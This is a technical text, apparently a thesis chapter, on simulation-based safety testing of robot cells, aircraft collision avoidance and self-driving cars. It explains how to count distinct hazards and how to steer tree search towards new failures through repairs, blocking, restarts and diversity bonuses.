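Suppose a log records the place of each collision in metres and the force in newtons. Two collisions happen 3 metres apart, on opposite sides of the cell, with forces of 140 and 150 newtons. The straight-line distance between their log entries is $\sqrt{3^2 + 10^2} \approx 10.4$. Two others happen at the same spot with forces of 140 and 155 newtons, so the distance between their entries is 15. By this measure, the two collisions at the same spot differ more than the two on opposite sides of the cell.

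Dividing each variable by its range helps. With ranges of 5 metres and 100 newtons, the distances become 0.61 and 0.15, which puts them in the order an engineer would expect. Corso and colleagues describe the same remedy for safety scores in which large numbers outweigh small ones, but they warn that the tester may not know the ranges in advance.

Timing causes a similar problem. If two workers take the same route but one starts a second later, comparing their positions at each time step will show them apart the whole way. Comparing only the last second before contact would avoid this and would also ignore detours unrelated to the accident. But it could leave out the cause, as it would in B, where the worker presses the override button long before reaching the robot.

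### Clusters and the choice of threshold

A distance says how different two failures are, and a clustering method then turns those distances into groups. A simple method links any two failures whose distance is below a threshold and treats each connected set as a cluster. Suppose a search finds six collisions along a fence, at 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1.4, 1.6 and 3.0 metres from one end. The count depends entirely on the threshold:

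| Threshold | Clusters | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | each collision alone | 6 |
| 0.25 m | {0}, {0.3, 0.5}, {1.4, 1.6}, {3.0} | 4 |
| 0.5 m | {0, 0.3, 0.5}, {1.4, 1.6}, {3.0} | 3 |
| 1.0 m | {0, 0.3, 0.5, 1.4, 1.6}, {3.0} | 2 |
| 1.5 m | all together | 1 |

A tester who picks the threshold after seeing the results can report any of these numbers. It helps to look for a range of thresholds that all give the same count. Here, every threshold between 0.3 and 0.9 metres gives three clusters, which suggests that the collisions fall into three places. There may still be more or fewer than three flaws, because one missing fence panel could explain the first two clusters, and two separate flaws could cause collisions at the same spot.

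The linking rule also affects the number of clusters. At a threshold of 1.0 metre, the simple method puts the collisions at 0 and 1.6 metres in one cluster because other collisions between them link the two. A stricter method that requires every pair in a cluster to be within 1.0 metre would keep three clusters.

With the simple method, the number of clusters can fall as the search finds more failures. If a seventh collision occurs at 0.95 metres, it joins the first two clusters at a threshold of 0.5, leaving two clusters instead of three. This makes it harder to estimate from the cluster count how many hazards remain to be found.

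### Descriptors

A descriptor reduces an episode to a few features, such as the part of the body hit, the robot that hit it, where it happened and the safeguard the worker got past. Two failures with the same features count as the same hazard. Descriptors are easy to read and quick to compare, but someone who knows the system has to choose the features.

They suit another of Huck's workplaces, in which two robots work side by side, each with its own scanner field. A worker who enters through the right-hand field and reaches across to the left can touch the left robot before anything stops it, and the same can happen in the other direction. Recording which robot was hit and which field the worker entered makes this pattern obvious, even if the walking routes vary a lot. Recording the body part as well would split the pattern, since a worker might touch the same robot with a hand in one episode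 and with the head in another.

The mobile-robot case study, in which a learned worker kept causing similar collisions, used descriptors to measure variety. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) classified collisions by direction, speed and the robot's control mode, for example whether its laser scanner had triggered, and counted the classes each method found. The learned workers found about as many classes as random exploration, although they caused many more collisions.

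Speed is continuous, so a tester has to divide it into bands, which brings back the threshold problem. If one band ends at 1 metre per second, collisions at 0.99 and 1.01 will count as different. The number of possible classes also depends on the number of bands. With four directions and two scanner states, there are 24 classes if the tester uses three speed bands and 16 if the tester uses two.

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) compares generators of collision scenarios. It reduces each scenario to a fingerprint and counts the distinct fingerprints among those that ended in a collision. It separately measures how much each new scenario differs from earlier ones in the same run. One generator, ChatScene, scored high on this novelty measure, but its collisions fell into fewer groups. Varied inputs therefore do not guarantee varied failures, which is another reason to be careful with distances between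 actions. *Teach-to-Crash* also divides the number of distinct fingerprints by the number of scenarios executed, a ratio that fairly compares only searches of equal length. A search that finds three distinct fingerprints in 100 scenarios scores 3%, but if it finds nothing new in the next 900, its score drops to 0.3%.

The main weakness of descriptors is that they capture only the differences someone thought of. In a third workplace, a worker and a robot assemble a gearbox together. Huck expected the robot to crush the worker's hand or hit the worker's head. The simulation also produced an unexpected failure, in which the worker pressed the start button with an elbow while reaching for a part, and the robot started moving towards the worker's head and hands. If the descriptor contained only the robot and the body part, this failure would look the same as the expected collisions. The tester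 would need to have recorded how the robot started to see that the button was in the wrong place.

### Letting a program find the rules

A tester can have a program look for features that set failures apart, instead of choosing descriptors by hand. In *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017) did this for the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X. Their data, from stress tests of a prototype, contained 10,000 simulated encounters between two aircraft, 863 of which were near mid-air collisions. Each encounter had 77 variables, recorded once a second for 50 seconds.

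The method is a form of decision tree, which sorts records through a series of yes-or-no questions. In an ordinary decision tree, each question is whether a single number is above or below some value. Here, each question is a logical statement about the whole encounter, such as "at some point, an advisory is active and the pilot is responding". An advisory is an instruction from the system to the pilot, for example to climb. A grammar, a set of rules for building statements, determines which questions the program may use. It ensures, for instance, that the program compares an aircraft's heading with angles and not with climb rates.

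At each branch, the program searches for the statement $e$ with the lowest value of

$$f(e) = w_1 I_G + w_2 N_e$$

where $I_G$ measures how mixed the two resulting groups are, $N_e$ is the size of the statement, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights. The measure of mixing, called Gini impurity, adds up $p(1-p)$ for each label in a group, where $p$ is the share of records with that label. A group of which 90% are near collisions scores $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. A pure group scores 0 and an evenly mixed one 0.5. The second term favours short statements that people can understand.

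Every path through the finished tree gives one category, and the answers along the path describe it in words. One tree produced 16 categories, six of them for near collisions. Lee and colleagues describe three of the six:

- In the first, the aircraft keep their vertical separation until one suddenly climbs or descends towards the other. In the example, this happens five seconds before the near collision. The pilot takes five seconds to respond, so probably no reasonable system could prevent it.
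- In another, the aircraft cross in altitude early on and seem to be separating. The system withholds an advisory to avoid a needless alarm, and the aircraft then turn back towards each other.
- In the last, the aircraft cross in altitude while a pilot is still reacting to the first advisory. When the pilots follow their instructions, they bring the aircraft closer together.

These descriptions are far more useful to an engineer than 863 separate plots. The second and third descriptions point to particular decisions by the system, while the first may not describe a flaw in the system. The ACAS X developers also received the results and used them in their work.

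But the number six is not a count of hazards. Lee and colleagues allowed at most four questions in a row, which gives at most $2^4 = 16$ categories. The tree reached the four-question limit, so a limit of five might have given more categories. The formula for $I_G$ also adds the scores of the two groups without weighting them by size, so it barely penalizes splitting off a tiny group. One of the six categories contained just two encounters.

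A more basic limitation is that the formula rewards the program for separating near collisions from safe encounters, not for separating one flaw from another. If two flaws show the same warning signs, their failures will end up in one category. The trees also mislabel some encounters. On encounters held back from training, they gave the right label 95.9% of the time on average, compared with 91.4% for always answering "no near collision".

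One way round this would be for a person to label some failures by hazard, then train the same kind of tree on them to sort the rest. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues trained such a tree to recognise eight words of Australian Sign Language from the movements of instrumented gloves, and it was right 98.7% of the time. A tree for sorting failures would need enough labelled examples of each hazard, however, and it could not recognise a hazard missing from those examples.

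### The repair test

If a hazard is an underlying flaw, the most direct way to test whether two failures share one is to repair it. The tester replays the first failure, works out what went wrong and changes the simulation so that the failure no longer occurs. The tester then replays the other failures in the changed simulation, and those that disappear belong to the same hazard as the first. For Huck's 22 sequences and two flaws, this would take only 44 episodes.

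In the control-panel workplace, the repair test sorts the three sequences better than the error distance does. A faster stop prevents A but has no effect on B or C, which bypass the scanner.

B and C also show that one flaw can hide another. Suppose the repair disables the override, so that the second button starts the robot in the normal way. The worker may still reach the robot before the delayed stop takes effect. Both flaws therefore need repair, and the tester should list the episode under both hazards.

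The result also depends on the size of the repair. A cover over the start button in the gearbox workplace would prevent the elbow accident and leave the other collisions unchanged. A light curtain in front of the robot is a much broader repair. Huck tested the workplace with a curtain, although a slow one. Among the sequences the abstract model had marked, the number confirmed unsafe fell from 45 to 13, and another 11 that the model had overlooked, including the elbow accident, became safe. If the test used the curtain as its repair, an awkwardly placed button and an unguarded robot would count as the same hazard. Switching the robot off would remove every failure, so the test needs to use the smallest repair that an engineer would actually make.

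Even small repairs don't always produce clear groups. Suppose collisions occur at 0, 0.8 and 1.6 metres along an open side of a cell, and the repair is a fence panel one metre wide. One panel can prevent the first two collisions or the last two, but not all three. The middle collision therefore shares a hazard with each of the others, but those two don't share one with each other. Deciding in advance where panels can go solves this, because each collision then belongs to one panel.

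A failure can also disappear by accident. If a repair slows the robot slightly, its arm may be somewhere else when the worker arrives, so the old sequence no longer produces the failure even though the flaw remains. Replaying each failure with several walking speeds and reaching positions makes overlooking the flaw less likely.

The repair test requires a simulation that the tester can change and someone who understands the system well enough to repair it. A tester who has only a supplier's compiled program may be unable to use the test. The test is also too slow to run after every episode of a search, when a program has to decide at once whether a failure is new. A practical compromise is to sort failures by descriptor during the search and use the repair test to check the descriptors.

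### Fixing the definition before the search

The following procedure combines the two.

1. **Write down what counts as one repair.** For a robot cell, this might be moving one fence panel, redrawing one scanner field, changing one stopping time or covering one button. Two failures are different hazards if they need different repairs from this list. The list can grow if the search turns up something unexpected, like the elbow accident.

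2. **Choose descriptors that point to those repairs.** The place of the collision points to a fence panel. The state of each safeguard at the moment of contact helps to separate a late stop from a missing one, and the way the robot started reveals an override. The force of the collision says how serious a failure is but often says little about its cause, so it may belong in the log and not in the descriptor.

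3. **Fix every band, range and threshold, and try them on a few known failures.** Sequences such as A, B and C are useful here, because the right answer is known and a poor rule gets them wrong.

4. **Run the search and sort the failures by the written rule.** With the full action sequences in the log, the tester can sort everything again later.

5. **Have a person check a sample from every group.** A purely random sample will mostly contain the commonest failure. Among 4,394 failures, the number that tree search caused in the flight computer, a group of ten would appear in a random sample of 20 less than 5% of the time. The reviewer should look at pairs from the same group, to find flaws that the rule has merged, and at pairs from neighbouring groups, to find a flaw that it has split. When the aim is to compare search methods, the reviewer shouldn't know which method produced which failure.

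6. **If the rule turns out to be wrong, change it and sort all the failures again.** This includes the failures from any other method in the comparison. The tester should report the counts under both the old and the new rule, together with the rules themselves.

A clean sample doesn't prove that the rule is right. If a reviewer checks 20 randomly chosen pairs from within the groups and finds no mistake, the true share of wrongly merged pairs could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Checking 60 pairs without finding a mistake would lower that limit to about 5%.

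## Repairing, blocking and restarting

Once a tester has a rule for telling hazards apart, the most direct way to find a second hazard is to repair the first. If that isn't practical, the tester can block the search from using the first hazard again, let episodes continue past it, or restart the search and hope that it finds a different hazard. All of these methods leave the selection formula unchanged.

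### Repairing the flaw and searching again

In 2020, Huck and colleagues described a procedure in which the user repairs each hazard before searching for the next. It needs no new programming, and a successful repair also lets the search reach any hazards that lay beyond the first collision. Huck and colleagues suggest repeating the cycle throughout the design stage, when changes to a robot cell are still cheap. The engineers have to fix the flaw eventually, so the main drawback is delay, because no search can run until someone has understood the accident.

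Finding each hazard takes few episodes. In the 2020 tests, the basic tree search needed on average 70 episodes to find the narrowed scanner field, 63 for the robot's protruding elbow and 35 for the missing piece of fence. If one cell had contained all three flaws and each had taken as many episodes to find as it did alone, three rounds would have taken about 168 episodes. The final round takes more because it has to run all its episodes to show that nothing is left. At 200 episodes from each of the two start points, that adds another 400.

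Even then, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no flaw remains. The same tree search missed the protruding elbow in two of ten runs. If the true miss rate is 20%, two searches with different seeds would both miss such a flaw one time in 25.

A repair can also hide another hazard. If an engineer responds to a collision by halving the robot's speed, a second collision elsewhere may drop below the force limit, then exceed it again when someone raises the speed to meet a production target. A repair may also create a new hazard. Moving the robot so that its elbow clears the maintenance bay, for example, could bring its arm closer to the scanner field on the other side. It therefore makes sense to replay all earlier failures after every repair, which takes one episode each, and then to search again with an empty tree, because the old averages come from the machine before the repair.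 The new search is needed because the replays show only whether the old failures are gone, not whether the repair has created new hazards.

A tester who doesn't want to wait for the engineers can patch the simulation temporarily, for example by putting a solid panel across a gap in the fence. The patch should be as small as possible and appear in the test report, since all later results depend on it.

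### Blocking a failure

Blocking leaves the flaw in the simulation and stops the search from using it. In the simplest form, the program closes a branch of the tree by marking the last node of the failing episode, and the selection step skips that node from then on. In a deterministic simulator this loses nothing, but it removes only one of the 656 billion sequences in the 2020 robot cell. Closing the branch after the sixth of the eight actions would remove 900 sequences, and closing it after the first would remove about 22 billion, most of which the search has never tried.

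The averages further up the tree need correcting too. Suppose that 50 episodes went through an action, 20 of them ended in the blocked collision with a reward of 1, and the other 30 averaged 0.17, so the stored average is 0.5. If the program closes the branch without correcting that average, the search will keep returning to the area because of rewards that are no longer available. Removing the 20 episodes from the totals lowers the average to 0.17.

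Huck and colleagues used a narrow block in their 2021 study of worker errors, which did not use a tree. In their example, a worker brings parts to a robot and an automated vehicle takes the finished parts away. Planted flaws allowed both machines to hit the worker. The program first simulated feasible action sequences with normal values for the worker's walking speed and the part's position. In a second stage, it adjusted these values in the riskiest sequences to raise the risk further. It blocked a sequence from this stage if the sequence had already caused an unsafe state. With 500 simulations, this method found 34 hazardous sequences on average, compared with 26.7 for random search. With 300 simulations, it had no advantage (16.9 against 17.2).

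Dropping these sequences made sense because the aim was to find as many hazardous sequences as possible. When the aim is to find different hazards, blocking them excludes too much, because a single sequence can expose different flaws at different walking speeds or part positions, and the program would stop searching that sequence after finding the first. It also excludes too little, because the program treats a sequence as new if two neighbouring actions have changed places, even when the worker has the same collision.

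Blocking a region around the collision gets rid of such near-copies, but the tester has to choose its size. Suppose a fence has two gaps, one between 0.8 and 1.2 metres from its end and one between 1.5 and 1.7 metres. The search finds a collision at 1.1 metres, and the tester blocks all collisions within a certain distance of it:

| Blocked distance | Share of first gap blocked | Share of second gap blocked |
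|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 25% | none |
| 0.1 m | 50% | none |
| 0.3 m | 100% | none |
| 0.5 m | 100% | 50% |
| 0.6 m | 100% | 100% |

With a distance of 0.1 metres, the search can keep finding the first gap, and with 0.6 metres it will never report the second. Distances from 0.3 to 0.4 metres work, but only because of where the first collision was. If it had been at 1.2 metres, no distance would have worked, because covering the first gap would have taken 0.4 metres and the second gap starts only 0.3 metres from there.

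Since the tester doesn't know where the gaps are, it is safer to start with a small block and enlarge it if near-copies keep filling the log. Near-copies waste episodes, but a block that is too large keeps any other hazard inside it out of the results, where the tester would not notice it was missing. It helps to define blocks by descriptors as well as distance, for example by blocking only nearby collisions in which the worker got past the same safeguard. At the end, the tester should lift the blocks and examine some of the failures they excluded.

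The program can recognise a blocked collision only after simulating it, so this kind of block saves no time on that episode. It guides the search by changing the episode's score. If the sensor-mat reward treated a blocked collision like an episode without an unsafe state, the collision would score between −1 and 0, which is better than any near miss, and the search would keep repeating it. A score of −100, the same as for a worker far from the robot, would prevent this. But a near miss just outside the block would still get almost −1, so the search might learn to stop the worker right at the edge of the block. Graded penalties for similarity to the blocked collision are one way to make the score change more gradually there.

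### Continuing after the first failure

If an episode continues after its first unsafe state, it may reach a second hazard, including one that can be reached only through the first. Whether the rest of the episode is meaningful depends on what the first failure would have done to the people and machines involved.

A tester should continue an episode after the first failure only if that failure has no lasting effects or the simulator models them. In the aircraft tests, the two aircraft in a near mid-air collision don't touch, so both fly on and the rest of the episode is as realistic as the start. A light contact between worker and robot is less clear. In the 2021 study of worker errors, Huck and colleagues counted a contact as unsafe above 70% of the force limit. After a contact at 80%, a worker could plausibly carry on, although a real person might also jump back. A hard collision could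 knock the worker over, and if the simulated worker walks on unharmed, the rest of the episode can't occur in reality.

The log then needs a separate entry for each failure within an episode. The 2020 simulator advanced in steps of 50 milliseconds, so a contact that lasts half a second produces ten unsafe states in a row. Counting a new failure only after the system has returned to a safe state ensures that this contact is counted once. Recording only the highest risk of each episode, as the program in the 2021 study did, can miss failures. If a worker bumped into the robot and later into the vehicle, the score would reflect only the more dangerous of the two.

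The reward for each kind of failure should also count only once per episode. Otherwise the worker can collect more reward by hitting the same robot repeatedly, much as the worker in the mobile-robot study collected rewards from a series of near-collisions.

Finally, the tester should try to reproduce the later failure without the earlier one. If it happens only after the first collision, repairing the first flaw may remove both failures. All this is worthwhile mainly for long episodes. In the 2020 cell, an episode lasted 1.6 seconds, which left little time for a second accident.

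### Restarting with new seeds

A restart discards the tree and begins again with a different random seed. The seed affects which actions enter the tree first and how the random rollouts turn out, so two runs can settle on different hazards.

Suppose a run always ends on one of three hazards, with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The chance that $n$ runs all miss a hazard with probability $p$ is $(1-p)^n$:

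| Probability that a run ends on the hazard | Chance that 20 runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | practically zero | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.003 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 0.36 | 59 |

The last column is approximately $3/p$, which gives 60 runs for the rarest hazard. About 41 of the 59 runs would end on the most common hazard, and the tester would learn nothing new from them.

Combining restarts with a single repair would take far fewer runs than restarting alone. If the engineers repair the most common flaw and the other two hazards keep their relative frequencies, the rarest one rises from 5% to about 17% of runs, and 17 runs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it. A well-chosen block could have the same effect.

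The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and have the same probabilities. This holds for runs with separate trees and separately drawn seeds if the start state, reward and simulator stay the same, but not for runs that reuse averages from earlier ones.

Independent runs don't help if $p$ is close to zero. A new seed changes the order in which the search tries things, but the reward still favours the same behaviour. If one hazard scores far better than another, almost every run will end on it. With $p = 0.001$, the tester would need about 3,000 runs. Because nobody knows $p$ in advance, identical results are hard to interpret. If 20 runs all end on the same hazard, other hazards could still account for as many as 14% of runs, at 95% confidence. After 20 such runs, a different start state, a different reward or a block is likely to achieve more than another 20 seeds.

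Independent trees can also run in parallel on several processors, which takes less time for the same amount of computation. But the results from one tree can't guide others that started at the same time. A tester who runs the trees in batches can repair or block the hazards found in one batch before starting the next.

### Many short searches or one long one

For a fixed number of episodes, more restarts mean shorter runs, which can help find more hazards. In the two-branch example, a single run of 1,000 episodes visited the lower-scoring left side only about 15 times and had a 26% chance of finding its hazard. A run of 100 episodes visits the left side about seven times, because each new tree has to try both sides before the search can concentrate on one. Ten such runs make about 68 visits, which raises the chance to 75%.

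Restarting also lets the search try more first actions. With the earlier progressive widening settings, a run of 200 episodes can try only 15 of the worker's 30 first actions, and a run of 20 episodes can try five. If each short run draws its five at random, ten of them will together try about 84% of the first actions.

Restarting extremely often, though, turns tree search into random search. After ten episodes, a tree contains almost no information about which actions raise the risk metric, so it can't guide the search towards a hazard that takes several precise steps to reach.

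Schadd, Winands and colleagues (2008), in *Single-Player Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, measured this trade-off on SameGame, a puzzle in which the player removes groups of same-coloured blocks from a board and scores more for larger groups. As in a deterministic robot simulator, there is no opponent, and the same moves always lead to the same result. Their tree search tended to get stuck in local maxima, so they restarted it with new seeds and kept the best solution from all the searches.

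Each of 250 puzzles had a total limit of 500,000 tree nodes. Splitting the nodes between two searches instead of using one search raised the average score by 140 points. Ten searches of 50,000 nodes did best, with an average of 2,970. With more than ten searches, scores fell because the trees were no longer deep enough. A single search with the same settings reached 2,806 even with 5 million nodes.

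Schadd and colleagues used settings that strongly favour moves with good results so far, which probably made restarts more valuable. With more balanced settings, a single search of 5 million nodes scored 3,008, slightly more than the ten short searches, but it used ten times as many nodes. The scores also don't measure variety, since ten searches that all found the same excellent solution would have scored as well as ten that found different ones.

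A later version of the study, *Single-Player Monte-Carlo Tree Search for SameGame* (2011), attributes the benefit to the searches sharing no information and so exploring different parts of the puzzle. It also compares one search from the starting position with a series of searches that commits to one move at a time. With about 60 seconds per puzzle, the series scored 2,880 and the single search 2,750. In a hazard search, restarts make early commitment less risky because each run can commit to a different first action. In the 2020 robot cell, the version that committed needed fewer episodes to find the narrowed scanner field (50 against 70) but more to find the protruding elbow (80 against 63).

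### Changing the start state

A new start state changes the search problem, so the search can find hazards that no seed would reveal from the old start, such as a flaw too far away to reach. However, the number of possible start states grows quickly.

*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) studies a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Five numbers describe the start: the pedestrian's position in two directions and speed, and the car's position and speed. Dividing each number's range into $b$ parts and running one search per combination takes $b^5$ searches, which is 32 for two parts, 243 for three and 100,000 for ten.

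Koren and Kochenderfer replaced these separate searches with one. An ordinary tree can't easily do this, because it identifies a node by the actions that led to it. If one episode starts with the car 30 metres away and another with it 40 metres away, the same actions lead to different situations, and the node would average the two. They used a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. It took the start condition and the previous action as input and produced the next action. Each training episode began from a randomly chosen start, so the network could apply what it learned from one start to similar ones.

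The network found collisions in all 32 combinations of ranges, while separate tree searches found them in 21. But the network had an advantage, because each tree search started from the centre of its combination and the network could try many starting points within it. When the network started from the same 32 centres, it found 25 collisions. That was more than tree search found, but two other kinds of network, trained separately for each centre, found 29 and 30. Koren and Kochenderfer also found that the most likely collision did not start from any of the centres, so a coarse grid would have missed it.

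All 32 collisions could still come from a single flaw in the car. The reward favoured likely collisions and had no term for variety, so the search covered many starting conditions but not necessarily many hazards. It also needed far more simulation than the robot-cell searches. Each training step used 500,000 simulated time steps, and the network took about 100 training steps to converge.

A tester with an ordinary tree search can still choose a few start states and run a separate tree from each. Fixing the number of runs per start in advance is better than letting the search select the start, because the search would soon concentrate on the start with the highest average reward.

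### Splitting a fixed budget

The right length for a run depends on how quickly successful runs find the hazard. The 2020 results for the protruding elbow give a rough idea. Eight of ten tree searches found it, and the ten runs averaged 63.3 episodes, with each of the two failures counted as 200. The eight successful runs therefore took 233 episodes in total, or about 29 each. At most three of them can have needed more than 60 episodes, since four runs of at least 61 would total at least 244. So at least five of the ten runs had succeeded by episode 60.

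If half of all 60-episode runs succeed, three of them have an 88% chance of finding the hazard. Single runs of 200 episodes, slightly more than the 180 in three short runs, succeeded 80% of the time. This comparison is very uncertain because it is based on only ten runs. The narrowed scanner field took 70 episodes to find on average, so 60 might be too few for that flaw.

A reasonable way to divide a budget is as follows:

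1. Spend about a sixth of it on a few long runs with different seeds, and note when each one first reaches an unsafe state.
2. Make the short runs slightly longer than the slowest success among the long ones.
3. Spend a little over half of the budget on short runs, divided evenly among the start states.
4. Let the results decide how to use the rest. If the short runs ended on several hazards, run more of them. If nearly all ended on one hazard, repair or block it and search again. If they found nothing, try a few much longer runs.

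These proportions are a judgement and have not been shown to be optimal. The closest evidence comes from the 2021 study of worker errors, in which Huck and colleagues varied how they divided 266 simulations between trying new action sequences and raising the risk of promising ones. Using 40% or 60% of the simulations for new sequences worked best, but they ran only three tests for most settings and warn that another workplace could give a very different result.

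With 6,000 episodes, for example, the tester might begin with five runs of 200 episodes each. If the slowest success comes at episode 90, the short runs can be 100 episodes long, and 35 of them use 3,500 episodes. That leaves 1,500 for the last step. The 35 short runs have a 95% chance of exposing any given hazard that at least 8% of runs end on. The tester would need 59 short runs, or 5,900 episodes (almost the entire budget), to have the same chance of exposing a hazard that 5% of runs end on.

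Using several start states makes these figures worse for any hazard reachable from only one of them. With four start states, each gets about nine of the 35 runs, and nine runs give a 95% chance of finding the hazard only if at least 28% of the runs from that start end on it. A simpler simulation would allow more episodes in the same computing time, but as Huck points out in the thesis, a less detailed model may not represent the real system accurately.

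## Rewarding failures that differ from those already found

A block gives every collision inside it the same low score. A diversity bonus is more gradual, because it grows with the difference between a new failure and the failures already on record. The program stores the failures it finds in an archive $F$ and scores each episode $e$ as

$$R'(e) = R(e) + \lambda \min_{f \in F} d(e, f)$$

Here $R(e)$ is the ordinary reward, $d$ is a distance between episodes, and the minimum is the distance to the nearest failure in the archive. The user sets the constant $\lambda$, which controls how much that distance affects the reward. The archive is empty when the first failure is found, so the program needs a fixed bonus for that failure.

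### How large the bonus should be

Suppose the archive holds one collision from hazard A, which scores 1.0, and that a second hazard, B, scores only 0.7. A repeat of A is rarely identical to the archived collision, so say it lies 0.1 away, while a collision from B lies 0.9 away. B outscores the repeat if

$$0.7 + 0.9\lambda > 1.0 + 0.1\lambda$$

which means that $\lambda$ must exceed $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$. The threshold is always the gap in reward divided by the gap in distance, so weaker hazards need a larger $\lambda$. A third hazard, C, that scores 0.4 and also lies 0.9 from the archive would need a value above 0.75.

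If $\lambda$ is too large, odd but safe episodes receive the highest rewards. Suppose a worker turns in circles in a far corner of the cell. The episode scores only 0.2, but it resembles nothing in the archive, so its distance is 1.5.

| Episode | Reward | Distance | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Hazard B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 1.15 | 1.60 |
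| Hazard C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| Circling worker (safe) | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.70 |

At $\lambda = 0.5$, B scores highest, but the circling worker scores higher than C. At $\lambda = 1$, the circling worker scores highest. C scores higher than the repeat only when $\lambda$ is above 0.75, and higher than the safe episode only when $\lambda$ is below 0.33, so no value of $\lambda$ puts C ahead of both.

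Capping the distance at 0.9 solves this. The circling worker then gets no more reward for being different than B or C do, and always scores below them. With this cap, any $\lambda$ between 0.75 and 1 ranks both hazards above the repeat and the safe episode below it.

Another solution is to give the bonus only to episodes that end in an unsafe state, but then it can't guide the search towards a second hazard until the search has already reached one. A very large $\lambda$ is still a problem, because the search will favour the strangest collisions over the realistic ones.

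A poor distance measure can make the bonus counterproductive. In the control-panel workplace, two sequences that exposed the same override button were eight errors apart, while two that exposed different flaws were only one error apart. A bonus based on that distance would be eight times as large for finding the same flaw again as for finding a different one.

### What the bonus does to averages

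The scores in the table are for single episodes, but a tree search compares averages. Suppose 88% of the episodes in A's branch end in a collision, the same share that failed in the flight-computer test, and only 2% of those in B's branch do. Episodes without a collision score 0 and earn no bonus. Raising $\lambda$ by 1 then adds 0.088 to the average of A's branch and 0.018 to the average of B's. No value of $\lambda$ can put B's branch ahead, even though each collision from B earns nine times the bonus of a repeat.

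Taking reward away from repeats works better. With distances between 0 and 1, the program can subtract $\lambda(1-d)$ from the reward of each failure. At $\lambda = 0.89$, a repeat of A drops from 1.0 to 0.2, while a collision from B loses only 0.09. The selection formula with $c = 0.5$ would divide 1,000 episodes roughly as follows, if B's collisions score 0.7 and the lower reward for repeats applies from the start:

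| Reward for a repeat of A | Average of A's branch | Episodes in B's branch | Chance of finding B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.88 | 2 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 41 | 56% |
| 0 | 0 | about 620 | practically 100% |

The improvement will be smaller if near misses beside hazard A still earn high rewards. A tester should therefore check which episodes score highest after a penalty takes effect, as well as whether the repeats have stopped.

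### Dissimilar crashes at a crosswalk

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) tried a diversity bonus with Monte Carlo tree search in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. In their simulation, two cars drive one behind the other towards a crosswalk while a pedestrian sets out from each side. The search controls how the pedestrians accelerate and how much noise enters the cars' sensors. A failure occurs when the lead car comes within half a metre of a pedestrian or of the other car.

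To compare two paths of different lengths, the program cuts each into $n$ segments, takes the centre of each segment and averages the distances between matching centres. Writing this distance as $D$, the reward for a failure with path $\tau$ is

$$\frac{\gamma}{\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{\mu} D(\tau, \tau_i)$$

where $\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_\mu$ are the highest-scoring failures found so far, up to a number the user chooses, and $\gamma$ plays the part of $\lambda$. In the ordinary reward, an episode without a failure loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between car and pedestrian, so odd but safe episodes have little chance of winning.

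The tree search ran for the same number of iterations with and without the bonus, and returned 25 failures each time:

| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | With diversity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Lead car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows too closely | 0 | 6 |

In the ordinary search, the typical failure was a pedestrian walking into a car that had already stopped. With the bonus, the search also found two other types, both of which may point to faults in how the cars drive, though 15 of the 25 failures were still of the original type. This is direct evidence that a diversity bonus can work in a tree, but it comes from one comparison. Corso and colleagues report no repeats with other seeds, and a different seed alone might have changed the mix of failures. They also give no value for $\gamma$.

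The formula uses the average distance to the failures in the archive, not the distance to the nearest one, so a repeat can get the same value as a new failure. Suppose the archive holds two collisions, one at each end of a 10-metre fence. A new collision in the middle is 5 metres from both, so its average distance is 5 metres. An exact repeat of one archived collision is 0 metres from that collision and 10 metres from the other, so its average is also 5 metres. The nearest distance distinguishes the two cases, because it is 5 metres for the new collision and 0 for the repeat.

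Corso and colleagues dealt with unavoidable crashes in a separate experiment. They counted a crash as a failure only if the car had broken a set of driving rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for more than a chosen share of the time. In most of the crashes found with this reward, the car broke the rules for over a quarter of the time. But this experiment used trust region policy optimisation, which trains a single policy instead of building a tree, so the result may not carry over to tree search. They left combining the two rewards to future work.

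Two of the same researchers, Du and Driggs-Campbell, continued with tree search. In *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), they added knowledge about driving to the reward and report more diverse failures at a crosswalk than ordinary adaptive stress testing found. For *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023), they asked people to label moments of highway driving as dangerous or safe. They trained a neural network on the labels and gave the search a higher reward for moments that the network classified as dangerous.

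They again describe the resulting crashes as more diverse, meaning that the share of dangerous moments varied more from crash to crash. A single flaw could produce both a crash with 20% dangerous moments and one with 60%. The reward included no comparison with earlier crashes, so the study does not test a diversity bonus. It does show that rewarding danger can make crashes more informative. In one of two starting situations, the median share of time that the car broke the driving rules rose from 21% to 32%.

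### Old averages under a new reward

A diversity bonus changes the reward while the search is running. Each addition to the archive makes similar episodes worth less, but the tree still holds averages from before the change. Suppose the program updates its archive in batches, and a branch has 200 visits with an average of 1.0 when repeats drop to 0.2. After $n$ more visits, the average is

$$\frac{200 \times 1.0 + 0.2n}{200 + n}$$

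This average takes 120 more visits to fall to 0.7, the value of a rival branch. With 2,000 earlier visits, it would take 1,200. The exploration bonus will send some episodes to the rival branch sooner, but the search will still waste many episodes on a hazard the tester already knows because the old average falls so slowly.

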